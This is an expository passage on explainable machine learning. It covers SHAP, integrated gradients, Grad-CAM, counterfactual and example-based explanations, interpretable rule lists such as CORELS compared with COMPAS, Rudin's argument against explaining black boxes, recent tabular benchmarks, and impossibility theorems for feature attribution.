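The explanations clearly helped these students identify the fault, but the test conditions were favourable. The model had a single crude fault that is easy to see in a picture, and the students knew what a misleading correlation was. Twelve had already thought of snow before seeing the explanations. No comparison group simply looked at the ten images twice, so some of the change may come from having a second chance to answer. The students also never saw a sound model, so the experiment cannot show whether LIME would have made them distrust that as well.

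### SHAP and the Shapley value

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory to divide joint effects among a model's inputs. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If the employees arrive one at a time, each person's fair share of the profit is the average amount it rises when they arrive, taken over every possible order of arrival. This average is the person's Shapley value. SHAP applies the same calculation with inputs in place of employees and the model's prediction in place of profit.

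For a model with *M* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum covers every group *S* of the other inputs, including the empty group. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it is given the patient's values for only the inputs in *S*. The second bracket is therefore the change in output from adding input *i*. The fraction in the first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

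The sepsis model has two inputs and therefore two orders.

| Order | Points added by lactate | Points added by blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 45 − 20 = 25 |
| Blood pressure first | 45 − 15 = 30 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average | 20 | 15 |

Lactate receives 20 points and blood pressure 15, which together account for the whole rise from 10% to 45%. Each share includes half of the 20 points that come from the combination of the two findings.

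A Shapley value divides up a prediction the model has already made. It does not predict what would happen after a change, so the 20 points are not the benefit of bringing the lactate down. In this model, a patient with low blood pressure and normal lactate has a risk of 15%, so the score would fall by 30 points.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) justifies this rule by three properties. Local accuracy means the base value and all the attributions add up to the prediction. Missingness means an absent input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that an input contributes more, or the same, in every combination of inputs, its attribution does not fall. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have all three properties among explanations that add up one number per input.

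LIME's usual weights do not guarantee the first of these. With the factor-of-four weights in the sepsis example, LIME's linear model starts from −2.8, adds 26 and 21, and arrives at 44.2% instead of 45%. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same regression produces Shapley values if one replaces the closeness weights with

π(*z*′) = (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*)],

where *k* is the number of inputs that are on and C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* inputs out of *M*. The weight is infinite when every input is on or every input is off, which forces the linear model to match the prediction and the base value exactly. This version, Kernel SHAP, needs only the ability to run the model.

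The number of input combinations doubles with each extra input, so a model with 46 inputs, like the additive model for pneumonia, has about 70 trillion. Kernel SHAP therefore samples combinations, which brings back some random variation. Other versions of SHAP work faster by using the structure of decision trees or neural networks. Chen and colleagues compare 24 algorithms for estimating Shapley values.

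### Leaving an input out

The formula needs *v*(*S*), the model's output when it has only some of the inputs, but most models cannot run with inputs missing. SHAP software fills the gaps with substitute values, and the choice of substitutes can change the explanation completely. Training a separate model for every group of inputs would avoid the need for substitutes, but it would be very slow and would explain the new models instead of the one the hospital uses.

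One option is a fixed baseline, such as the patient with normal lactate and normal blood pressure in the sepsis example. If the baseline is instead a patient with normal lactate and low blood pressure, the starting risk is 15%, and lactate gets all 30 points of the rise and blood pressure none. The model and the patient are the same, but the explanation now compares the patient's risk with that of other patients with low blood pressure rather than with a healthy person's. Both comparisons are sensible, so the operator needs to know which one is being used.

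A poorly chosen baseline can produce meaningless attributions. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that predicts from height, weight and gender, with a baseline of zero for every feature. Being male gets an attribution of 0 if the data codes men as 0, but −10 for the same man in an equivalent model that codes men as 1. Using an average as the baseline avoids this problem but may describe an impossible person, such as one who is half male.

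Many versions use a whole population instead of one baseline. The marginal method fills each gap with values from randomly chosen people and averages the results. For a linear model with weight *w*ᵢ, this gives φᵢ = *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − average of *x*ᵢ). Suppose raised lactate adds 1.1 to the log-odds and one patient in five has it. A patient with raised lactate then gets a lactate contribution of 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and a patient without it gets −0.22. A normal result counts as evidence against sepsis because some other patients have an abnormal one.

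Random substitution can create impossible people, such as a patient with one person's weight and another's body mass index. The conditional method avoids this by drawing substitutes only from people who resemble the patient on the known inputs. But weight and body mass index are closely related, so knowing one reveals much of the other, and the two share the credit even if the model uses only one. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

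Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used three of its ten inputs, but the conditional method gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. They also point out that if no two patients share any exact value, a single input is enough to identify the patient, so whichever input comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over every order then gives every input the same attribution. In practice, software needs a rule for how similar two patients must be to count as a match, or another model to estimate the missing values.

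Which method is better depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know whether the model uses body mass index needs the marginal method. The conditional method is more useful to an auditor who suspects that a model uses race indirectly, through correlated inputs such as postcode. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the proof that Shapley values are unique loses its meaning when there are so many versions. The proof loses at least most of its practical value, since it holds only once someone has chosen how to leave inputs out.

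The word "SHAP" on a screen does not show whether the values were calculated with the conditional or the marginal method. Lundberg and Lee defined their values with the conditional method, then suggested treating the inputs as independent to make the calculation manageable, which amounts to using the marginal one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, whereas Chen and colleagues found both in common use and the marginal one much easier to estimate. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another option, which fills in the missing inputs according to a diagram of what causes what, but nobody has a reliable diagram for most hospital data.

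### Heat maps from gradients

Kernel SHAP and LIME treat the model as a sealed unit. With a neural network, a user who has access to the inside can take a faster route through gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes very slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the plain version for images. If *S*_c is the network's score for a class *c*, such as "pneumonia", the saliency of pixel *i* is

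*s*ᵢ = ∂*S*_c/∂*x*ᵢ.

One backward pass through the network, the same type of calculation that training uses, gives this value for every pixel at once. The software usually ignores the sign and displays large values as bright spots. The user chooses the class and few other settings.

A bright spot on the map marks a place where a small change in the image's brightness would alter the score, but that place does not necessarily count in favour of the diagnosis. The maps are also noisy, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) warns.

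Plain gradients can also miss an important input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function of one input whose output rises steadily from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1 as the input increases. At an input of 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1 instead of 0. A network that is very confident in its answer may be in a similarly flat region.

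Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image *x*′ to the real image *x*:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ] dα.

*F* is the network's output, and α moves from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. With a black baseline, the path is a series of pictures that brighten from black to the original. For the function with a plateau, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the function's total rise.

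This is an instance of completeness, the property that the attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs:

Σ IGᵢ(*x*) = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′).

Completeness also lets the user check the arithmetic. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total to within 5% of the correct figure. If the total is further off, the user adds steps.

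The total is always correct, whatever the baseline, so it cannot show whether the baseline was a good choice. The factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) is zero wherever the image matches the baseline. With a black baseline, a completely black pixel gets no credit even if the network is responding to its darkness. This could matter for an X-ray, where air looks dark and air in the wrong place is a sign of a collapsed lung.

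Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and the inputs rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attribute the whole increase to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the path. Shapley values attribute half to each input, because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". They had also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a short list of desirable properties. Other researchers then found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave repaired versions of the argument.

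Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrated the method on a network that grades eye disease in people with diabetes. The attributions were concentrated on a few small spots in the retina that looked like lesions, and they were positive around the edges of the spots and negative inside. The researchers inferred that the network was responding to the boundary of each lesion. The method does not show how the network combines such details. It also cannot handle models made of decision trees, such as the current version of Epic's sepsis model, because they have no usable gradients.

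### Grad-CAM

Most medical heat maps come from Grad-CAM, a coarser method introduced in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). An image network usually contains convolutional layers, each of which produces a stack of small grids. Each grid records where in the picture a certain pattern occurs, and patterns in the last convolutional layer tend to correspond to whole objects or their parts. Grad-CAM combines the grids from that last layer into a single map.

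The user picks a class *c* and a layer. For each grid *A*ᵏ in that layer, the method averages the gradient of the class score *y*_c over all *Z* cells:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*_c/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ.

This average is the weight of the grid. The method then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ).

Suppose one grid responds to cloudy patches in the lung and has a weight of 0.5 for pneumonia, while another responds to clear lung and has a weight of −0.2. A cell with values of 3 and 1 in these grids gets 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 and is highlighted. A cell with values of 0 and 4 gets −0.8, which the method sets to 0. The radiologist therefore sees what counted towards pneumonia but not what counted against it. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they probably belong to other classes, and because the maps sometimes highlight more than the chosen object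 without this step.

In the networks tested, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 cells. When this grid is stretched over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The stretching produces the smooth coloured overlay on the screen, which contains no detail finer than these blocks. Earlier layers have smaller cells but separate the classes less well.

Grad-CAM's heatmap changes with the class the user asks about, which is its main advantage over finer maps. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlights the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". Methods that trace gradients back to individual pixels gave nearly the same map for both. But highlighting the cat does not show whether the network relied on its stripes, ears or outline. Similarly, highlighting the lower left lung does not show which features there the network relied on.

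### Counterfactual explanations

A heat map or a list of weights shows what contributed to the output. A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. In the standard example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if the applicant had earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations mainly for people subject to automated decisions, to help them understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time without having to follow the model's internal logic.

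To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for an input *x*′ that is close to the real input *x* but gives a chosen output *y*′. It minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving far from the real case. The computer raises λ in stages until the output is near enough to *y*′. The search can get stuck, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points. The different results can serve as alternative explanations.

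Everything depends on the distance *d*. Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ.

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input *k* typically varies between people. Dividing by it puts all the inputs on a comparable scale, and adding up absolute differences favours solutions that change only a few inputs.

In the sepsis example, either abnormal finding alone leaves the patient's risk below the alert threshold of 25%, so there would have been no alert if either lactate or blood pressure had been normal. Suppose a normal result would mean lactate 2 units lower or blood pressure 25 units higher, and the typical variations are 0.5 and 10. Dividing each change by its typical variation gives distances of 4 for lactate and 2.5 for blood pressure, so the search returns blood pressure. Without this scaling, the distances would be 2 and 25, and the search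 would return lactate. A nurse who sees only one of these explanations might not realise that the other is equally true.

Wachter and colleagues show that a poorly chosen distance can lead to unrealistic suggestions. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test, then looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, one student would have had to raise a grade average of 2.7 to 8.4, far above the top of the usual scale. With the scaled distance, the same student needed an entrance test score of 34.9 instead of 18.3, with no change to earlier grades.

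The scaled counterfactuals also exposed a bias. For both Black students in the example, the counterfactual changed their race to white and raised their test score, which shows that race affected those predictions. The same model's counterfactuals for the three white students did not change race. Wachter and colleagues warn that when a counterfactual leaves out an input, this is not evidence that the input had no effect.

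Operators may find the counterfactual most useful for checking data. A nurse who learns that the alert depends on the lactate result, and knows that the laboratory had a problem with that sample, has a good reason to order another test. The counterfactual is a poor guide to treatment, however, because the search changes each input as if the others would stay fixed and uses no medical knowledge of cause and effect. In Wachter and colleagues' diabetes example, a woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. This describes how the model calculates her score, and changing her insulin might do nothing for her health.

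The method is harder to apply to images because the nearest picture with a different output often differs only by changes too small to see. Researchers already knew such pictures as adversarial examples, which can be used to make a network give wrong outputs. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought the method was not yet reliable for images. The second network in the COVID-19 study, which turned negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, dealt with this problem by learning what real X-rays look like.

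### Explanation by similar examples

Software can explain a result by showing the past cases closest to the current one, along with their outcomes, much as a radiologist might explain a diagnosis by pointing to a similar old film. It can measure closeness using the original inputs or the numbers inside a neural network. The internal numbers usually better capture what the network treats as similar, but people cannot interpret them.

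*Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's slides on the US defence research programme, describes a version that Rutgers University built with GE Healthcare for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The radiologist sees the X-ray next to example images with and without the condition. The software picks the examples that should best teach the viewer why the classifier decided as it did, rather than simply retrieving the most similar images.

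Influence functions start from the training data. In principle, one could remove a training case, retrain the model and see how much the prediction changes:

influence of case *i* = *f*(*x*) − *f*₋ᵢ(*x*),

where *f*₋ᵢ is the model trained without case *i*. Doing this for thousands of cases would take far too long, so the method estimates the change without retraining. A prototype network (ProtoPNet) builds the comparison into the model itself, classifying an image by how closely its parts match typical parts that it has learned. It is not a post hoc method, because the comparison produces the prediction.

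With any of these methods, someone has to choose how many examples to show and whether to include cases with the opposite outcome. Five similar patients who all had sepsis look like strong evidence, but the evidence is weaker if the next twenty most similar patients did not have it. The examples also don't show which features make the cases similar. A network may treat two X-rays as similar because they came from the same scanner, while the radiologist looks for a resemblance in the lungs and may well find one. Showing real patients' records can also raise privacy problems.

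### Which methods are still in use

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Their search ran to November 2025. The studies used 33 methods. Grad-CAM was the most common with 20 uses, followed by SHAP with 9, integrated gradients and LIME with 6 each, and plain saliency maps and counterfactuals with 5 each. Influence functions and ProtoPNet had 2 each. Almost half of the studies date from 2025, so the counts partly reflect recent practice.

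The counts come from research on images, which favours heat maps. They do not show what hospitals have installed, or which methods are used with models that take laboratory values and other records, where Grad-CAM cannot be used because there is no image.

The methods differ in how much access to the model they need, which often determines which ones a hospital can use. If a vendor supplies only scores and does not let the hospital run the model on altered inputs, the hospital cannot use any of the attribution methods. None of the methods directly gives the chance that a particular alert is wrong, and each also has more specific limits.

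| Method | What it answers | Access it needs | Question it leaves open for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which parts of this input raise or lower the output, according to a simple model of nearby cases? | Ability to run the model on many altered inputs | How well does the simple model fit here? |
| SHAP | How does the difference between this output and a baseline divide among the inputs? | Ability to run the model; faster versions need its internal structure | How far would the score fall if this finding were normal? |
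| Plain gradients | Where would a tiny change in the image alter the score most? | Gradients from inside the network | Does the bright area count for the diagnosis or against it? |
| Integrated gradients | How does the change from a baseline image divide among the pixels? | Gradients at many points between the two images | What pattern do the highlighted pixels form for the network? |
| Grad-CAM | Which broad regions count towards this class? | Gradients and grids from a convolutional layer | What in the region matters, and what counted against the class? |
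| Counterfactual explanation | What nearby input would have given a different output? | Ability to run the model; gradients speed up the search | What other changes would have done the same, and would any of them help the patient? |
| Similar examples | Which known cases resemble this one, or influenced the prediction? | Stored cases, and usually the network's internal numbers or its training data | In what respect are these cases similar? |

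## Whether interpretable models could have replaced opaque ones

Post hoc methods leave the opaque model in place. The alternative is to use a readable model from the start, but in the mid-2010s many people assumed that its predictions would be worse. The US defence agency's call for research on explanation included a graph in which methods became less accurate as they became easier to explain. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the graph was not based on data and that its axes had no units. According to *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), many practitioners were reluctant to give up the accuracy of black boxes and preferred to add explanations afterwards.

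Rudin also objects to comparing methods on a fixed dataset, because analysts who can read a model notice faults in the data, correct them and train again. She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. This is her own account of the project, and she gives no figure for those improvements.

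### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that apply in order, so each case gets the prediction of the first rule it matches. The invented sepsis model fits into four lines:

1. If lactate is raised and blood pressure is low, the risk is 45%.
2. Otherwise, if lactate is raised, the risk is 20%.
3. Otherwise, if blood pressure is low, the risk is 15%.
4. Otherwise, the risk is 10%.

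LIME and SHAP had to split the joint effect between the two findings, whereas the list gives the combination its own line. But the order of the lines matters. Line 3 covers only patients with normal lactate, so it does not give the risk for everyone with low blood pressure. Near the end of a long list, a reader has to remember all the earlier conditions that the patient did not meet.

Choosing the rules is computationally hard. Ordinary decision-tree software picks the best first question, then the best next one, and never revises its earlier choices. Checking every possible list is infeasible, because 2,000 candidate rules can form more than 10¹⁹ ordered lists of six.

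Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, searched by sampling instead. Their data covered 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Within a year of diagnosis, 14% had a stroke. From 4,148 inputs, mostly drugs and medical conditions, the software collected about 2,200 candidate rules. Each rule combined at most two findings and applied to at least 10% of patients. The program then started from a random list and repeatedly tried adding, removing or moving a rule, favouring lists with a high value of

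P(list | data) ∝ P(data | list) × P(list).

The first factor on the right is higher for lists that fit the recorded strokes. The second favours short lists, here about three rules with one condition each. The data justified a somewhat longer list:

| Rule, in order | Risk of stroke within a year |
|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| Otherwise, cerebrovascular disorder (an earlier stroke) | 47.8% |
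| Otherwise, transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| Otherwise, blocked or narrowed carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% |
| Otherwise, altered state of consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
| Otherwise, aged 70 or under | 4.6% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% |

Lists like this one had an average AUC of 0.756, compared with 0.774 for random forests and 0.704 for ordinary decision trees. CHADS₂, a five-factor score that doctors already used, reached 0.721. The comparison with CHADS₂ favours the new lists because they were trained on patients from the same database, whereas CHADS₂ had been calibrated on 1,733 other people.

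Letham and colleagues also tried averaging the predictions of all the sampled lists, which raised the AUC by only 0.019, to 0.775. Nobody can read such an average, so even within this one method there was a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

### CORELS and the recidivism data

Sampling may miss the best list. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, developed a program, CORELS, that finds the best list and proves that no better one exists. It minimises

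share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ at 0.005, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 0.5% of the training cases. For each unfinished list, the program calculates the lowest total that any extension could reach. If this is no lower than the total for the best complete list so far, it discards that list and all its extensions. The search ends when no unfinished lists are left to check. The proof covers only lists made from the candidate rules, and only their fit to the training data.

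Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on data from 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, whom the authorities had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. One of the resulting rule lists predicted a new charge within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicted no new charge for everyone else.

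Lists of this kind correctly classified 66.5% of the people whose data was held back from training. COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, correctly classified 66.0%. Random forests, logistic regression and the other methods tested did not differ significantly in accuracy from either.

None of these results is impressive, since predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. The comparison with COMPAS is also uneven, because CORELS had trained on local data and the researchers had reduced the ten-point COMPAS scale to a yes or no. COMPAS may not even be complex. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The tie with COMPAS therefore suggests that secrecy did not improve accuracy, and the tie with random forests is better evidence about whether complexity did.

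Both COMPAS and the rule lists wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. A reader of the rule lists can at least see a likely reason, because the lists use only age, sex and earlier offences, and the Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more recorded offences.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin, a co-author of both rule-list papers, built a general argument on results like these.

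1. A post hoc explanation cannot match the opaque model in every case. If it did, it would be an equivalent model in readable form, and nobody would need the original.
2. Some explanations are therefore wrong, and the operator cannot tell which. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong one time in ten.
3. In high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, people need a correct account of the model so that they can find its mistakes and combine its output with facts it lacks.
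4. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation is always faithful.
5. When the inputs are meaningful columns in a table, interpretable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones.

She concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models.

Step 1 works for explanations that imitate the model, as LIME's do, but less well for counterfactuals. The statement "There would have been no alert if lactate had been normal" can be exactly true of a model without being a copy of it. Rudin objects that explanations of this sort leave too much out. She shows saliency maps of one dog photograph for the classes "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" that look essentially the same.

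An imitation can also misdescribe how a model works even when it predicts the model's output well. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found an effect of race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other factors correlated with race.

Step 2 goes too far if it means that people can never use an explanation method that is sometimes wrong. Doctors use laboratory tests that are sometimes wrong, but they usually know how often the tests are wrong and which patients' results to treat with caution. Operators seldom know either of these things about an explanation method.

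The COMPAS recidivism score does not account for how serious the current offence is, so judges have to consider that themselves. Rudin suspects that many do not know the score leaves it out. Errors are also likely with long questionnaires. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake.

The argument depends most on step 5. If readable models were much less accurate, wrong predictions would harm more people, and a faithful account of each prediction might not make up for that.

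### Why a simple model may exist

One reason to expect step 5 to hold is that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all the models that are nearly as good as the best one, *f*\*:

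{*f* : loss(*f*) ≤ loss(*f*\*) + ε}.

Loss measures a model's errors, and ε is how much extra error one is willing to accept.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which the Rashomon set must contain a simple model. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within distance δ, where distance measures how much two models differ. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ, then there is a simple model within δ of the ball's centre, and that model is also in the set. If several such balls fit in the set without overlapping, it contains several simple models.

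Noise in the data tends to enlarge the set of models with similar accuracy, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). When people with identical records have different outcomes, a model gains nothing from drawing very fine distinctions between them. This fits the recidivism data, where no method got far above 66%. *Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests, as a rule of thumb, running several very different algorithms. If they score about the same, a simple model may do as well.

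*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that for many problems there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Its proof supports a narrower claim because it assumes that a simple model lies close to every complex one, which is the point in doubt for tasks such as reading X-rays. "Simple" can also mean a polynomial of lower degree, which may not help a nurse understand the model. Equally accurate models can also treat individuals differently. Two models that are each right for 90% of patients can disagree about up to 20% of them.

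### Replies to the argument

The type of data is the clearest limit on replacing opaque models with interpretable ones. A list of rules about the brightness of 150,000 pixels would explain nothing to a radiologist, and rules about the thousands of pressure readings in a second of recorded sound would be just as unhelpful. Individual words are meaningful, but "sign of infection" and "no sign of infection" differ by only one word, so a model has to account for order and context. Rudin accepts that deep learning is much more accurate on images and that interpretability is harder to define for them. She favours building some readable structure into the network, as prototype networks do.

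Readable types of model can grow too large to read. One additive model of hospital readmission, for example, had more than 4,000 terms. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a comparison of interpretable methods, limited decision trees to six levels of questions because deeper trees would typically have had hundreds or thousands of nodes.

Building a small, accurate model takes computer time and skilled analysts. In the same comparison, software that searches for the best small tree took about 100 times as long to train as ordinary tree software, but its trees were much smaller and almost as accurate. On records of police stops in New York, CORELS needed about 70 seconds to prove that a three-rule list was optimal, but about 27 minutes when the settings allowed six to ten rules. Computer time on this scale is cheap, and the shortage of analysts who can build such models is probably a bigger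 obstacle. Rudin admits that many organisations have no such analysts.

Vendors have another reason to prefer opaque models, since it is hard to charge per use for a model that consists of three published rules. Rudin sees policy as the only remedy. She suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require vendors to report the accuracy of an interpretable alternative.

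Some vendors defend secrecy because people could game a published model. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that people who raise their credit score also become better borrowers. This argument is much less convincing for fraud or network security. A thief who learns that the system checks transfers above £1,000 can steal £990 at a time and avoid the check.

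Even a small, public model helps only if people read it correctly, and clear models did not help people catch errors in one well-known experiment. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But the study also found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

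### What the benchmarks show

Recent comparisons at first seem to contradict one another. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model, the interpretable type that did well on the pneumonia data, with seven common machine-learning models. After 68,500 runs on 20 datasets, it concluded that there was "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. In the *TabArena* benchmark (2025), however, linear models performed far worse than the best opaque ones.

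By late 2026 the leading methods were tabular foundation models. These large neural networks are trained on many tables, often artificial ones, and can make predictions for a new table without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 41 methods on BeyondArena, a collection of 142 datasets. The table below shows the top method and three older ones. XGBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees.

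| Method | Rating, yes-or-no and category predictions | Average error gap | Rating, numerical predictions | Average error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,405 | 10% | 1,498 | 4% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,090 | 23% | 1,100 | 10% |
| Random forest, tuned | 940 | 28% | 917 | 14% |
| Linear model, tuned | 918 | 32% | 741 | 25% |

The ratings work like chess ratings. As *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains, a lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss. The ratings count a narrow win the same as a wide one, so the error gap is more informative. This gap is the percentage by which the best method on each dataset reduces a given method's error, averaged over the datasets. If error is 1 minus the AUC, a gap of 32% is the difference between an AUC of 0.85 and one of about 0.90.

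Most triage systems predict categories, and at this task linear models were close in accuracy to random forests, a standard opaque method of the 2010s. XGBoost, available by the middle of that decade, was clearly more accurate than both. The best models of 2026 are further ahead still, so a hospital that chose a linear model instead would lose more accuracy now than in 2016.

But linear models represent readable models poorly. BeyondArena's 41 methods include no additive models or rule lists. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested additive models and small trees on 216 datasets, but did not compare them with opaque models. Additive models performed best, beating linear ones by a wide margin on numerical predictions but only slightly on yes-or-no predictions. This may explain why Kruschel and colleagues found so little difference between additive and opaque models. But their study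 predates the foundation models of 2026, so it cannot show whether additive models match those.

Averages also hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares logistic regression and decision trees with XGBoost on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity. The better of the two readable models trailed XGBoost by 0.015 on two datasets but by 0.19 on another. The researchers were promoting their own method, so they had some reason to make the older readable models look weak.

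The benchmarks show that the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies. They suggest that such models could have replaced many of the opaque ones used on tabular data in the 2010s, usually with a small loss of accuracy, but they don't identify which opaque models could have been replaced. Finding out means training a good interpretable model on the same data and comparing the two, as Rudin's weaker proposal would require.

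Some newer designs make only part of the system readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a foundation model that predicts by averaging the outcomes of past cases, using weights an operator can see. The network that computes how similar each past case is to the new one is still opaque. The model's accuracy over 55 datasets was within 0.2% of the opaque original's.

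Another option is to use interpretable rules only where they work well. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested this on decisions about kidneys from deceased donors. The rules settled 93.5% of cases, and the average measured harm from errors was 9.1% higher than with XGBoost. Where the rules were most certain, the harm was essentially no higher.

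## Whether the explanations describe the model: proofs and computer tests

Where an opaque model stays in use, post hoc explanations help staff only if they are faithful to the model. Researchers usually do not know which features of an input, such as an X-ray, a network actually used, so they have tested faithfulness indirectly. Some have proved what an attribution can and cannot reveal about a model. Others have scrambled a network's weights to see whether its explanations change, compared heat maps with radiologists' markings, or checked whether different methods agree about the same prediction.

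### What an attribution reveals about small changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two common inferences from attributions are unreliable with SHAP, integrated gradients or any other method that is both complete and linear. The first is that if lactate gets a large positive attribution, the risk score will rise when lactate rises. The second is that if lactate's attribution is near zero, lactate doesn't matter.

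Completeness is the property already described for integrated gradients. In its general form, the attributions φⱼ for a case *x* add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)].

An explanation method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Developers usually count completeness and linearity as advantages. LIME and plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them.

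The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes some values beyond the small range of changes the user is asking about. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not. As stated, the theorem also excludes tree models, such as the current version of Epic's, because their output changes in steps, although similar examples are easy to build for them.

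Suppose somebody sees the attribution for one input and has to say whether a small increase in that input would raise or lower the output. Let *a* be the chance of a correct answer when the output would rise, and *b* the chance when it would fall, each measured on the model where the person's method of reading attributions does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

*a* + *b* ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1. No way of reading the attributions can therefore guarantee a better result than ignoring them.

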